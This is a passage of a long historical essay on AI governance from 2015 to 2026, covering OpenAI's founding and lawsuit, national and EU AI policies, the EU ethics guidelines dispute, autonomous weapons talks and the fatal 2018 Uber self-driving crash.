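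The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promise. Their verdict form covered only the time limit, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The appeal will probably be difficult, because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact that have substantial evidence behind them. Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the judge considered the date on which the time ran out to be such a finding.

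### How fear led to more laboratories

Altman told the jury that part of the reason for starting OpenAI was that "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person". This matches what the founders wrote to each other ten years earlier, so it was probably sincere. The reasoning went roughly like this:

1. Someone will build AGI whatever anyone does.
2. Whoever builds it first may gain enormous power.
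3. The people now in the lead cannot be trusted with it.
4. So people who can be trusted should build it first.

The argument depends mostly on step 1, which nobody in the released emails tests. Altman covered it in one sentence before asking for a laboratory. It may have been true, but in 2015 Google was so far ahead that it had little need to hurry, and a well-funded competitor gave it a reason to. Karpathy also pointed out in 2018 that if OpenAI could not seriously compete and still published its research, it might be making things worse by helping Google for free.

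Almost anyone can apply step 3 to almost anyone else. Musk used it against Hassabis, and Sutskever and Brockman then used it against Musk. A group of researchers left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about safety. Musk founded xAI, and in 2024 Sutskever left OpenAI to start Safe Superintelligence. Each of these founders had fairly good reasons to distrust the people they left, and each added another competitor.

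The defence is that several laboratories can check one another, and that a world with only Google's AGI would have been worse. Nobody can rule that out. Mallaby is inclined to think a race was inevitable, partly because of China. But the founders hardly mentioned China in their early emails. Musk brought it up only in July 2017, when he read that Beijing wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030 and thought this might be "another reason to change course".

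Competition made it harder to be careful. According to Mallaby, OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT in November 2022 because it had heard a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch something similar. Hassabis had once hoped to build AGI slowly with a single team of scientists, but five months after ChatGPT's release he told Mallaby that "this is wartime".

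## Laws, strategies and agreements made by governments

Governments passed very few laws about AI in this period, but they published many documents about it, such as strategies and lists of principles, which a minister can issue within months. From 2016 to 2019, the most important binding rules for AI in general were a few articles in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

### The United States

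The most detailed official passage on loss of control from these years is probably one paragraph in an American research plan. The Obama administration published NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* in October 2016, on the same day as its report on AI policy. (NITRD is the programme that coordinates federal research on computing.)

The fourth of the plan's seven strategies is about safety. The officials gave several reasons why an AI system might do harm. Its surroundings may be too complex for anyone to test it fully, it may keep learning after its release, and its users may behave unpredictably. Its programmed goals may also differ from what the programmers intended, as with the robot vacuum cleaner that dumps its own dirt. The officials then considered systems that might one day rewrite their own software, and asked for research on four things:

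- ways for a system to monitor whether its behaviour still fits its designers' goals
- ways to confine a system while people evaluate it
- ways for a system to learn its users' values
- values that a system provably cannot change when it modifies itself

This is close to what Nick Bostrom and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had requested that summer, and the officials cited the research agenda from the 2015 open letter. But the officials also wanted long-term research on creating general AI, which they said most researchers believed was "still decades away". They did not suggest that progress on building it should depend on progress on controlling it.

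Later administrations kept the plan and added to it. *The National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan* (White House, 2019) added an eighth strategy, on partnerships with industry, universities and allies. The *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (National Science and Technology Council, 2023) added a ninth, on international cooperation.

In December 2017, members of both parties in the US Congress introduced the FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have created a committee to advise the Commerce Department on subjects such as jobs, competitiveness and bias. Unusually, the bill defined artificial general intelligence (AGI), but it would not have regulated anyone. The Algorithmic Accountability Act of April 2019 would have required large companies to check their automated decision systems for bias and correct any they found.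 Neither bill passed, but Congress created an advisory committee on AI in January 2021 as part of a defence law.

On 11 February 2019 Donald Trump signed an executive order called "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which bound only federal agencies. According to Rowe's *White House emphasizes AI in updated R & D strategy*, Trump called on the government to prioritise AI research. He also told agencies to share more data and train more workers, but provided no new money. He mentioned privacy and civil liberties but not AGI.

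The order also required guidance on regulation, and the White House published a draft in January 2020, about five months late. Its ten principles included fairness, safety and public participation. Officials told agencies to avoid steps that would "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth" and warned them against holding AI to an impossibly high standard as a precaution. In 2017, Elon Musk had instead urged the governors to regulate AI proactively. The final version of the guidance, published in November 2020, excluded general AI.

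Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018. Its chairman, Eric Schmidt, and one of its members, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, had both publicly doubted that people would lose control of AI. The 15 members also included executives from Amazon, Google and Oracle. The commission's final report, in March 2021, was mostly about competition with China. But the members went further than Trump's executive order on AI by advising the government to watch for more general AI and to invest in keeping such systems in line with human goals.

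In October 2023 Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025. By December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, whereas the most ambitious proposal for that department in 2017 was a committee. None of the three is law, and any of them would need Trump's signature.

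### Britain

In June 2017, the House of Lords, the unelected upper house of the British Parliament, appointed a 13-member committee to study AI. The committee read 223 written submissions, heard 57 witnesses and took a lesson in programming a neural network. Its report, *AI in the UK* (2018), was largely about present harms and the British economy.

The peers limited themselves to narrow AI because, they wrote, there had been "little to no progress" towards AGI. For this they cited only the written evidence of the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. Wooldridge was well qualified to judge, but the committee had also visited DeepMind, a company that existed to build AGI, and could have weighed his view against DeepMind's. The committee concluded that the real risks of AI were "far more mundane, yet still pressing".

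The House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee was quite strict about the mundane risks. The UK government replied two months later in *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018).

| What the Lords wanted | What the government answered |
|---|---|
| No general AI law for now | Agreed |
| No AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless it can explain its decisions | Too much emphasis on transparency might deter development |
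| An industry scheme to tell consumers when AI makes important decisions about them | Businesses can decide for themselves for now |
| Research grants only for applicants who have considered misuse | Agreed, within existing reviews |
| A global summit in London by the end of 2019 | No commitment |

The most important disagreement is in the second row. The Lords accepted that nobody could fully explain the decisions of a deep neural network, and they were willing to delay some uses of the technology until somebody could. Ministers thought that explaining deep learning decisions might be "prohibitively difficult". They were right about the difficulty, but it was also why the Lords wanted a delay.

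Britain created the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which ministers had announced in autumn 2017 as the first body of its kind in the world, according to Covington's *The UK Government's response to Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation consultation* (2018). The centre had £9 million to advise the government on gaps in the rules for data and AI, but it could not make rules itself. It later published a study of bias in automated decisions, but it never became the independent statutory body that ministers had planned. The government disbanded the centre's advisory board in 2023 and renamed the centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in 2024.

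In December 2020 another Lords committee reviewed the results of the 2018 recommendations. According to Wiggin's *Government publishes response to House of Lords Liaison Committee Report*, the peers wanted better coordination and thought it was time to stop deciding what the ethics of AI were and start putting them into practice.

Britain held its global summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four years later than the Lords had suggested. The Lords had wanted a common framework for ethical AI, but the ministers and executives at Bletchley mainly discussed the most advanced models, including the danger of losing control of them. The government founded an AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, to test such models.

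Official language has changed just as much. In December 2025 Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a minister, told Parliament that the possibility of AGI and superintelligence "must be taken seriously". A month later, the government noted in a debate that some experts expected AGI by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). The law has changed more slowly. On 22 January, Baroness Ritchie of Downpatrick, from the governing party, asked about the government's promise to consult and legislate on AGI (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

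Britain still has no such law. On 30 November 2026, in the Prime Minister's Office statement *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) reported that Burnham had indicated international principles should come before a British bill.

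### Robots and data in the European Union

The European Parliament's legal affairs committee set up a working group on robots and AI in January 2015, the same month as the open letter. In a 2016 draft, the committee's rapporteur, Mady Delvaux, warned that AI might surpass human intelligence within a few decades and threaten humanity's control over its own destiny. In the resolution it passed on 16 February 2017, the Parliament kept only a milder statement that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term.

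Most of the resolution concerned accidents. The members wanted compulsory insurance for self-driving cars and a fund for victims it did not cover. They also asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to consider giving robots a legal status of their own, to make clear who was liable for damage. The members attached a code of conduct for robotics engineers and model licences for designers and users, according to *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues, 2019).

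The resolution was not binding, because the European Parliament can ask the Commission for a law but cannot propose one. The Commission never took up the idea of legal status for robots. It proposed a directive on liability for AI in 2022 and dropped it in 2025. A separate revision of the rules on defective products, which extends them to software, applies from 9 December 2026, nearly ten years after the resolution.

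The EU's binding law was the General Data Protection Regulation, which it adopted in 2016 and began to enforce in May 2018. Under Article 22, an organisation may not let a computer alone make a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on someone. The rule has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that another law permits. A person who has consented can still demand that a human review the decision. Regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rule.

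Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers only decisions made entirely by automated means. If a bank's computer rejects a loan and a clerk clicks to confirm, the bank can argue that a human made the decision. Daly and colleagues noted that lawyers disagreed about what the article required and whether it was adequate. The EU's highest court settled part of the dispute only in December 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

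The regulation is still the best example of a government acting on one of the three strands of concern before 2020. Its drafters had present harms in mind and did not mention AGI. Companies had to follow it regardless of their own AI principles.

### The expert group and its red lines

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people to write ethics guidelines for AI. They published a draft in December, received more than 500 comments, and finished the guidelines on 8 April 2019. Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group, describes the process in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

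The group built its guidelines around "trustworthy AI", meaning AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. It started with four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. From these it derived seven requirements, such as human oversight and privacy, and then turned each requirement into questions that a developer could answer about a particular system. Few organisations had gone that far beyond abstract principles by 2019, but the guidelines were voluntary.

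Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, soon told reporters how it had weakened the text. The group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who worked for the online retailer Zalando, to draw up "red lines", uses of AI that should never be allowed in Europe. They held workshops and proposed several. According to Metzinger in Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, industry members then pressed the group to delete the term everywhere, along with the word "non-negotiable". The forbidden uses became "critical concerns", which a developer should weigh against other things.

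Industry had half of the 52 seats, with 23 members from companies and three from industry associations. Four members were experts in ethics. Ursula Pachl, who represented European consumer organisations and had different interests from Metzinger, largely supported his account. She said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl of DigitalEurope, a lobby group for technology companies, had made sure the red lines were removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. It is easy to check that the words are missing.

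Metzinger called the guidelines "ethics washing", but he also thought they were the best in the world. In the article quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he described them as a compromise he was "not proud" of, and called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because, he argued, only people can be trustworthy.

Other members saw it differently. The philosopher Coeckelbergh wrote in *AI HLEG publishes Ethics Guidlines* (2019) that he was proud to have contributed. The campaign group Access Now, which also had a seat, supported the guidelines but insisted in *Laying down the law on AI* that they could only be a first step.

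The best defence came from Luciano Floridi, another philosopher in the group, in *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics* (2019). He worried about "ethics shopping", in which a company picks whichever of the 70 or so existing codes already fits its behaviour. One authoritative public standard makes this harder to hide. Floridi also accepted that some companies used ethics to lobby against good laws, and thought the remedy was to pass the laws and expose the lobbying. His argument works for comparing companies, but critics have less to hold a company to if the standard contains no prohibitions.

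The group's next report, in June 2019, partly addressed Metzinger's criticism. Its 33 recommendations urged governments to ban the mass scoring of individuals and to promise not to carry out mass surveillance. Daly and colleagues pointed out that the language of red lines had returned in this report, which was addressed to politicians, but the text addressed to companies still did not include it.

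### How long-term risk became a footnote

Metzinger and some colleagues had also written a section on long-term risks, including systems that might become too intelligent to control or develop consciousness. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, the computer scientist Virginia Dignum and Floridi, threatened to leave the group if that section stayed. It was also removed, but industry was not mainly responsible. Only a footnote remained, which said that some members took such risks seriously and that "many others consider this unrealistic".

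Smuha calls AGI "the most blatant example" of a topic on which the public comments contradicted one another, and says the group was just as divided. The mathematician Haggstrom had worked with Metzinger on text that the group did not use, and he shared Metzinger's disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019).

Metzinger complained about losing both the red lines and the long-term section, but the two disputes were different. Companies had money at stake in the red lines. Dignum and Floridi seem to have objected to the long-term section because they thought it was bad science and would discredit the rest. Metzinger considered its scenarios very unlikely but wanted to keep them because the harm would be so great. His reasoning resembles the insurance argument in the open letter's research agenda, and the group never really answered it.

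### From the guidelines to the AI Act

In February 2020 the Commission published a white paper that proposed binding rules for high-risk uses of AI. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh, who had disagreed about the guidelines, were both disappointed. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, they wrote that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. A year later the Commission proposed the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024.

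The Act owes a good deal to the expert group. Its preamble lists the seven requirements from 2019, and several of them, including human oversight and robustness, are now legal duties for high-risk systems. The red lines had mixed fortunes:

| Red line proposed by Metzinger and Bergmann | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Scoring citizens | Banned |
| Identifying people by facial recognition | Police may not do it live in public places, with exceptions |
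| AI that conceals what it is | Companies must tell people when they are dealing with a machine |
| Research on autonomous weapons | Military systems are exempt |

Ethics guidelines did not prevent a law in this case, which counts against the strongest version of Metzinger's charge, but they may have delayed it. The group suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 to finish the guidelines on time, and companies spent five more years without binding rules. The Commission would have needed much of that time anyway to draft a law and get 27 governments and the Parliament to agree on it.

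Loss of control, the idea in the footnote that many of the experts had called unrealistic in April 2019, was part of European regulation by August 2025. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no special rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, but legislators added them after ChatGPT appeared. A company that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations must now assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the Commission's code of practice lists loss of control among them.

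The Act applies in stages:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those makers |
| Originally 2 August 2026; the Commission proposed December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit |
| Originally 2 August 2027; the Commission proposed August 2028 | Rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices |

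The Commission proposed the later dates in November 2025, after companies complained that the technical standards they needed were not ready. The delay affects the rules on present harms, which had the most support in 2019, but not the rules on the most powerful models.

### China

China's State Council published its *New Generation AI Development Plan* in July 2017. The plan aimed to make China the world leader in AI by 2030, and to have laws, regulations and ethical norms for AI by 2025. It treated general AI as something for scientists to develop.

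In 2019 three Chinese groups issued principles within about two months. Daly and colleagues describe all three:

- The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute with government backing, published the Beijing AI Principles in May. It had support from leading universities and from the companies Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent.
- An industry alliance led by an institute of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology drafted a pledge of "self-discipline".
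- Experts appointed by the Ministry of Science and Technology published eight governance principles in June.

The Beijing principles called for continuous long-term planning for the risks of AGI and superintelligence, and for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race". The European group had reduced the same subject to a footnote a month earlier. The ministry's experts asked more vaguely for research on the risks of more advanced AI in future. Their most distinctive idea was "agile governance", or fixing problems as they arise, because the technology changes faster than China can pass laws.

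None of these principles was enforceable, and China's government, which wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, was unlikely to slow down because of them. But they are evidence against the common belief in Washington that nobody in China took the long-term dangers seriously.

China partly met the 2025 target for laws. It introduced binding rules for recommendation algorithms in 2022 and for chatbots in 2023, earlier than the EU or the United States. These rules deal with present harms and political control of content. The country still has no general AI law, and its planning agency said in November 2026 that it would speed up work on one, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*.

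### The OECD and the G20

In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 36 mostly rich countries, adopted the first set of AI principles agreed between governments. Six other countries joined, and the Trump administration endorsed the principles although it disliked regulation. Under the principles, which are broad enough for almost anyone to accept, AI should benefit people, respect rights, be transparent and safe, and have someone accountable for it. They do not mention AGI.

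A month later, ministers from the Group of 20 large economies approved principles based on the OECD's text. This added the support of China and Russia, which are not OECD members. The ministers described the principles as non-binding, which helps to explain why the United States, China and Russia agreed to them so quickly.

The OECD's work proved useful to legislators, who need a definition of AI. The EU based the one in its AI Act on the OECD's. In 2024 the OECD revised its principles to say that people should be able to override or safely shut down a system that behaves in undesired ways. This is close to the "control" problem in the research agenda of the 2015 open letter.

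The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, later wrote a treaty on AI. Its foreign ministers agreed on 17 May 2019 to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible (Ó Fathaigh 2019, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). Ienca and Vayena reviewed 116 documents for the committee that did this work, and advised that soft law should not replace mandatory rules (2020, *AI Ethics Guidelines*). They thought self-regulation by companies was particularly likely to be used to avoid such rules. The council adopted its treaty on 17 May 2024. Countries that join can choose how to apply it to private companies, which weakens it considerably.

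### Why governments moved as they did

| Act | Kind | Main concern | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation, 2016 | Binding law | Present harms | Not mentioned |
| US research plan, 2016 | Research programme | Progress in AI; safety, including loss of control | A goal and a risk |
| European Parliament resolution, 2017 | Soft law | Accidents and liability | A long-term possibility |
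| Chinese development plan, 2017 | National strategy | Leadership | A research goal |
| British data ethics centre, 2018 | New institution | Present harms | Outside its main work |
| US executive order, 2019 | Orders to agencies | Leadership | Not mentioned |
| EU expert guidelines, 2019 | Soft law | Present harms | A footnote |
| Beijing AI Principles, 2019 | Soft law | Present and long-term harms | Planning for its risks |
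| OECD and G20 principles, 2019 | Soft law | Present harms | Not mentioned |

Competition shaped nearly all of these acts. Germany justified billions of euros for AI almost entirely by the need to keep up with the United States and China, according to Daly and colleagues. Members of the Austrian government wanted to attract researchers by selling access to citizens' data, which would have conflicted with EU data law. Metzinger told Forschung & Lehre (2021), a German academic magazine, that Europe had already lost parts of the AI race and that trustworthy AI was meant to be its selling point. That plan gives a government a reason to write good guidelines, but also a reason to avoid rules that its own companies dislike.

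Governments also knew less about the technology than the companies did. A few British peers learned to program a neural network, but they could not have judged DeepMind's progress themselves. Officials therefore asked industry for advice. Companies and their associations held half the seats in the EU's expert group, and technology executives held several on the American security commission. In India, Daly and colleagues found, the private sector heavily influenced the national AI strategy, while academics and campaign groups rarely took part. Some of this was unavoidable because the companies employed so many of the people who understood AI, but governments could still have given more seats to academics and consumer groups, who were available and cost less.

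Experience helped European countries regulate personal data. They had done so for decades, so they already had regulators, court rulings and an older law to revise. Nobody had anything similar for an AI system that might resist its makers' control, and even Bostrom had advised against regulating such systems yet.

The effect of officials' inexperience is hard to separate from that of doubt about AGI, but later events help a little. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, doubt weakened quickly, while competition grew fiercer and officials had little time to become experts. Within about a year, Britain had held an AI safety summit, Biden had issued an executive order on AI and the EU had agreed on rules for general-purpose models. Doubt had therefore probably been the main obstacle to acting on loss of control, though it was not the only one. In 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order and Britain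 put off its promised AI bill, when ministers were taking AGI more seriously than ever but also wanted their countries to win the race to build it.

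## Three dangers that both companies and governments faced

Companies and governments often worried about different things. Ministers wrote about unemployment while software firms wrote about bias, which makes it hard to tell who took AI more seriously. Both had to deal with autonomous weapons, self-driving cars and facial recognition, so it is fairer to compare what they did about each of these. The warning about weapons was a forecast. Self-driving cars became urgent when one killed a woman, and the case against facial recognition was supported by error rates.

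### The weapons letter of 2015

On 28 July 2015, at a conference in Buenos Aires, AI researchers called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Their argument, in the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), goes roughly like this:

1. Weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves will be feasible "within years, not decades".
2. Unlike nuclear weapons, they need no rare materials, so any major military power could mass-produce them cheaply.
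3. If one major power pushes ahead, the others will almost certainly follow.
4. Cheap weapons reach the black market, and then terrorists, warlords and dictators.
5. So governments should ban these weapons before the race starts.

The signatories admitted that replacing soldiers with machines could reduce casualties for the side that owns them, but they thought it would also make it easier to go to war. They did not object to cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones. They also gave a professional motive for their opposition, which was that killer robots might turn the public against AI in general.

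The weak point is enforcement, which the letter does not discuss. The only difference between a drone that waits for a person's approval and one that doesn't may be software, which an inspector can't see from outside. If states can't check on one another, the fear of falling behind described in step 3 remains even after a ban.

By January 2016, 3,037 AI and robotics researchers and more than 17,000 other people had signed the letter, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015). Demis Hassabis and 21 of his staff at DeepMind signed it.

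### What companies promised

Companies first took a joint position two years later, in August 2017, when 116 founders of robotics and AI firms from 26 countries wrote to the UN. Until then, only one company, Clearpath Robotics of Canada, had formally called for a ban, according to the Future of Life Institute's press release for the letter, *Killer robots* (2017).

The press release said the founders urged a ban, but the word does not appear in their letter. *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) only asks governments to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". Fortune (2017) noticed the difference at the time. Many of the signatories also had little to lose, including the founders of Cafe X, which makes robot coffee bars, and Open Bionics, which makes artificial hands. The signatures of Hassabis and Elon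 Musk were more significant, because their companies could plausibly have won large military contracts.

The pledge of July 2018 was firmer. More than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals promised not to build, sell or use lethal autonomous weapons, or help anyone else to do so (Conn, 2018, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*). DeepMind signed as an organisation and Musk as an individual. But nobody was responsible for checking whether the signatories kept their promise, which is hard to apply to general-purpose models. By 2026 both Google and Musk's company xAI had agreed to let the Pentagon use their models for any lawful purpose. Neither had agreed to build a weapon, so each could say it had kept the promise.

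### The boycott of KAIST

KAIST, South Korea's leading technical university, gave the quickest response to any warning about weapons. In February 2018 it had opened a research centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Fortune (2018) cited local news reports that the centre would produce software for AI-based missiles, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters by the end of the year.

On 4 April Toby Walsh and more than 50 other researchers from 30 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, announced a boycott of KAIST. They would not visit the university, host its staff or join its research until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control" (Conn 2018, *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*). KAIST answered within hours, according to TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean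 university says no*. Its president, Sung-Chul Shin, soon made the promise in almost the same words, and the researchers ended the boycott on 9 April.

This is impressive, but the researchers had asked for very little. KAIST could keep the centre open and continue working with Hanwha. Shin also denied that KAIST had ever intended to build such weapons, and if that was true, the promise did not change the university's plans.

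### Thirteen years of talks

Governments discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its members agreed to do so in late 2013. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

In December 2016, 17 months after the researchers' letter, 123 member states agreed to begin formal discussions. The first meeting was due in August 2017, but the UN cancelled it because a few states had not paid their contributions, and the discussions began that November instead. Daly and colleagues note that some members tried to open negotiations on a treaty in 2018, but the United States, Russia and others blocked them.

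Support for a complete ban on autonomous weapons grew slowly, from 19 states in December 2016 to 26 by April 2018. The 26 included China, although it wanted to ban only the use of the weapons, not their development. By August 2020 the number was 30, according to DW. That figure comes from Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020), which reviewed the positions of 97 countries. The reviewers called the United States and Russia the "most problematic", as quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Ban ‘killer robots’ with international treaty, says Human Rights Watch*.

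In November 2019 the members of the convention adopted 11 guiding principles. They agreed that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them, since machines cannot be held accountable. The principles are not legally binding and add no prohibitions to the laws of war.

The Pentagon adopted its own five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, on the advice of a board that Eric Schmidt chaired. Its AI systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means that people must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Schmidt had suggested in 2016 that people would simply switch off a computer that got out of hand, but his board thought that systems had to be designed to make this possible. The Pentagon did not give up autonomous weapons. Its policy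 since 2012 has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander can exercise when launching a weapon, without approving each target.

### The review conference of November 2026

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. Before the convention's review conference that November, seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. The campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Being open to an agreement is a looser test than wanting a ban, so the count does not show that support had tripled since 2020.

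The proposal had majority support at the start of the week. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes what happened to its wording after that:

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
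| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but Reuters also reported that diplomats spent hours that night on a few words. Russia's chief delegate reportedly had no instructions from Moscow allowing him to accept any negotiations.

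Under the final text, a group of government experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it will be binding. The United States and Russia keep their veto. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) quotes a diplomat from a country that wanted a treaty as saying the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse". That seems about right, because the experts' previous task was to formulate only "elements" of an instrument. A full draft would be progress, but very little for a decade of formal talks.

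The states disagreed mainly about whether existing law was enough. Russia argued that the laws of war already covered autonomous weapons, and those laws do forbid attacks on civilians whatever the weapon. But they depend on someone having judged that a particular target was lawful. If a machine made that choice, it is unclear whom a court should try. Most governments at the conference thought the laws were not designed for machines that choose targets. The United States preferred voluntary norms.

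Some observers now want a treaty outside the convention, where nobody would have a veto. Governments banned landmines this way in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after consensus talks had stalled. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. They would also be missing from a similar treaty on autonomous weapons, and their absence would matter more because they are among the leaders in the technology.

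The 2015 forecast has held up fairly well. Activists say armed drones have already attacked targets independently in a few conflicts, although such weapons are not yet widely used, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

### Five seconds in Tempe

Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco in December 2016, without the permit that California required. Within a week the state revoked the registrations of its 16 cars. Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, invited the company to his state and promised it less regulation. (Ducey was also the governor who questioned Musk's proposal for an AI regulator seven months later.)

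On 13 March 2018 Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving unit, emailed executives to warn that a test car had been damaged nearly every other day in February, and urged them to run far fewer cars. The news site The Information published the email that December.

Five days after Miller wrote it, on the evening of 18 March, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe. A safety driver was at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot make rules, published its findings in November 2019. It reconstructed the last few seconds:

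- 5.6 seconds before the impact, the car's sensors detected Herzberg. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and kept changing its answer. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she would cross in front of the car. Uber's engineers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crossing.
- 1.2 seconds before, the software registered that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting, because false alarms made the cars brake too often.
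- 0.2 seconds before, the car began to slow down.

At about 70 km/h, or 19.4 metres per second, the car was roughly 19.4 × 5.6 ≈ 109 metres away when it first detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact. With hard braking of 7 metres per second squared, it needed 19.4² / (2 × 7) ≈ 27 metres to stop. The sensors therefore detected her early enough for the car to stop, but the software failed to stop it.

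The safety driver had been streaming a television show on a phone. Investigators called that inattention the probable cause, but they also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture". Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one a few months earlier, had no dedicated safety manager, and had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its computer was driving. The investigators listed Arizona's insufficient oversight as another contributing factor.

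### After the crash

Uber stopped its tests in all four test cities the next day. Toyota, which had nothing to do with the crash, paused its public tests the same week. Ducey suspended Uber's permission to test in Arizona on 26 March, eight days after Herzberg's death. The suspension covered only Uber. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, started a paid taxi service near Phoenix that December.

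Uber returned to public roads the same month, in Pittsburgh, with two people in each car, a camera monitoring the driver and the Volvo's emergency brake switched on. It had also removed the one-second delay. The investigators acknowledged that these were serious changes, but Uber could have made all of them before the crash. In December 2020 it handed the whole unit to a competitor, Aurora. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

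The federal government was much slower. In September 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety, published guidance on 12 topics and invited companies to publish voluntary assessments of their own safety. By November 2019 only 16 companies had done so, while more than 60 held permits to test in California alone. The investigators asked the agency to make the assessments compulsory and to evaluate them, but it did not.

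Its first binding measure came in June 2021, more than three years after the crash, when it ordered companies to report accidents involving self-driving and driver-assistance systems. Herzberg's death was probably not the main reason, since a new administration had taken office and Tesla's driver-assistance system had been involved in a number of crashes by then.

The order proved useful after an accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver knocked a woman into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. The order required Cruise to report the accident to the federal agency, which the voluntary guidance of 2017 would not have done. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports, and the agency later fined it $1.5 million. California suspended Cruise's driverless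 permits 22 days after the accident, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024.

In January 2025 the agency proposed a national review programme for self-driving vehicles, also voluntary. In June 2025 it narrowed the reporting order but kept it. The crash in Tempe ended one company's project but delayed the technology only a little, and Waymo now carries passengers without a driver in several American cities.

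### Gender Shades

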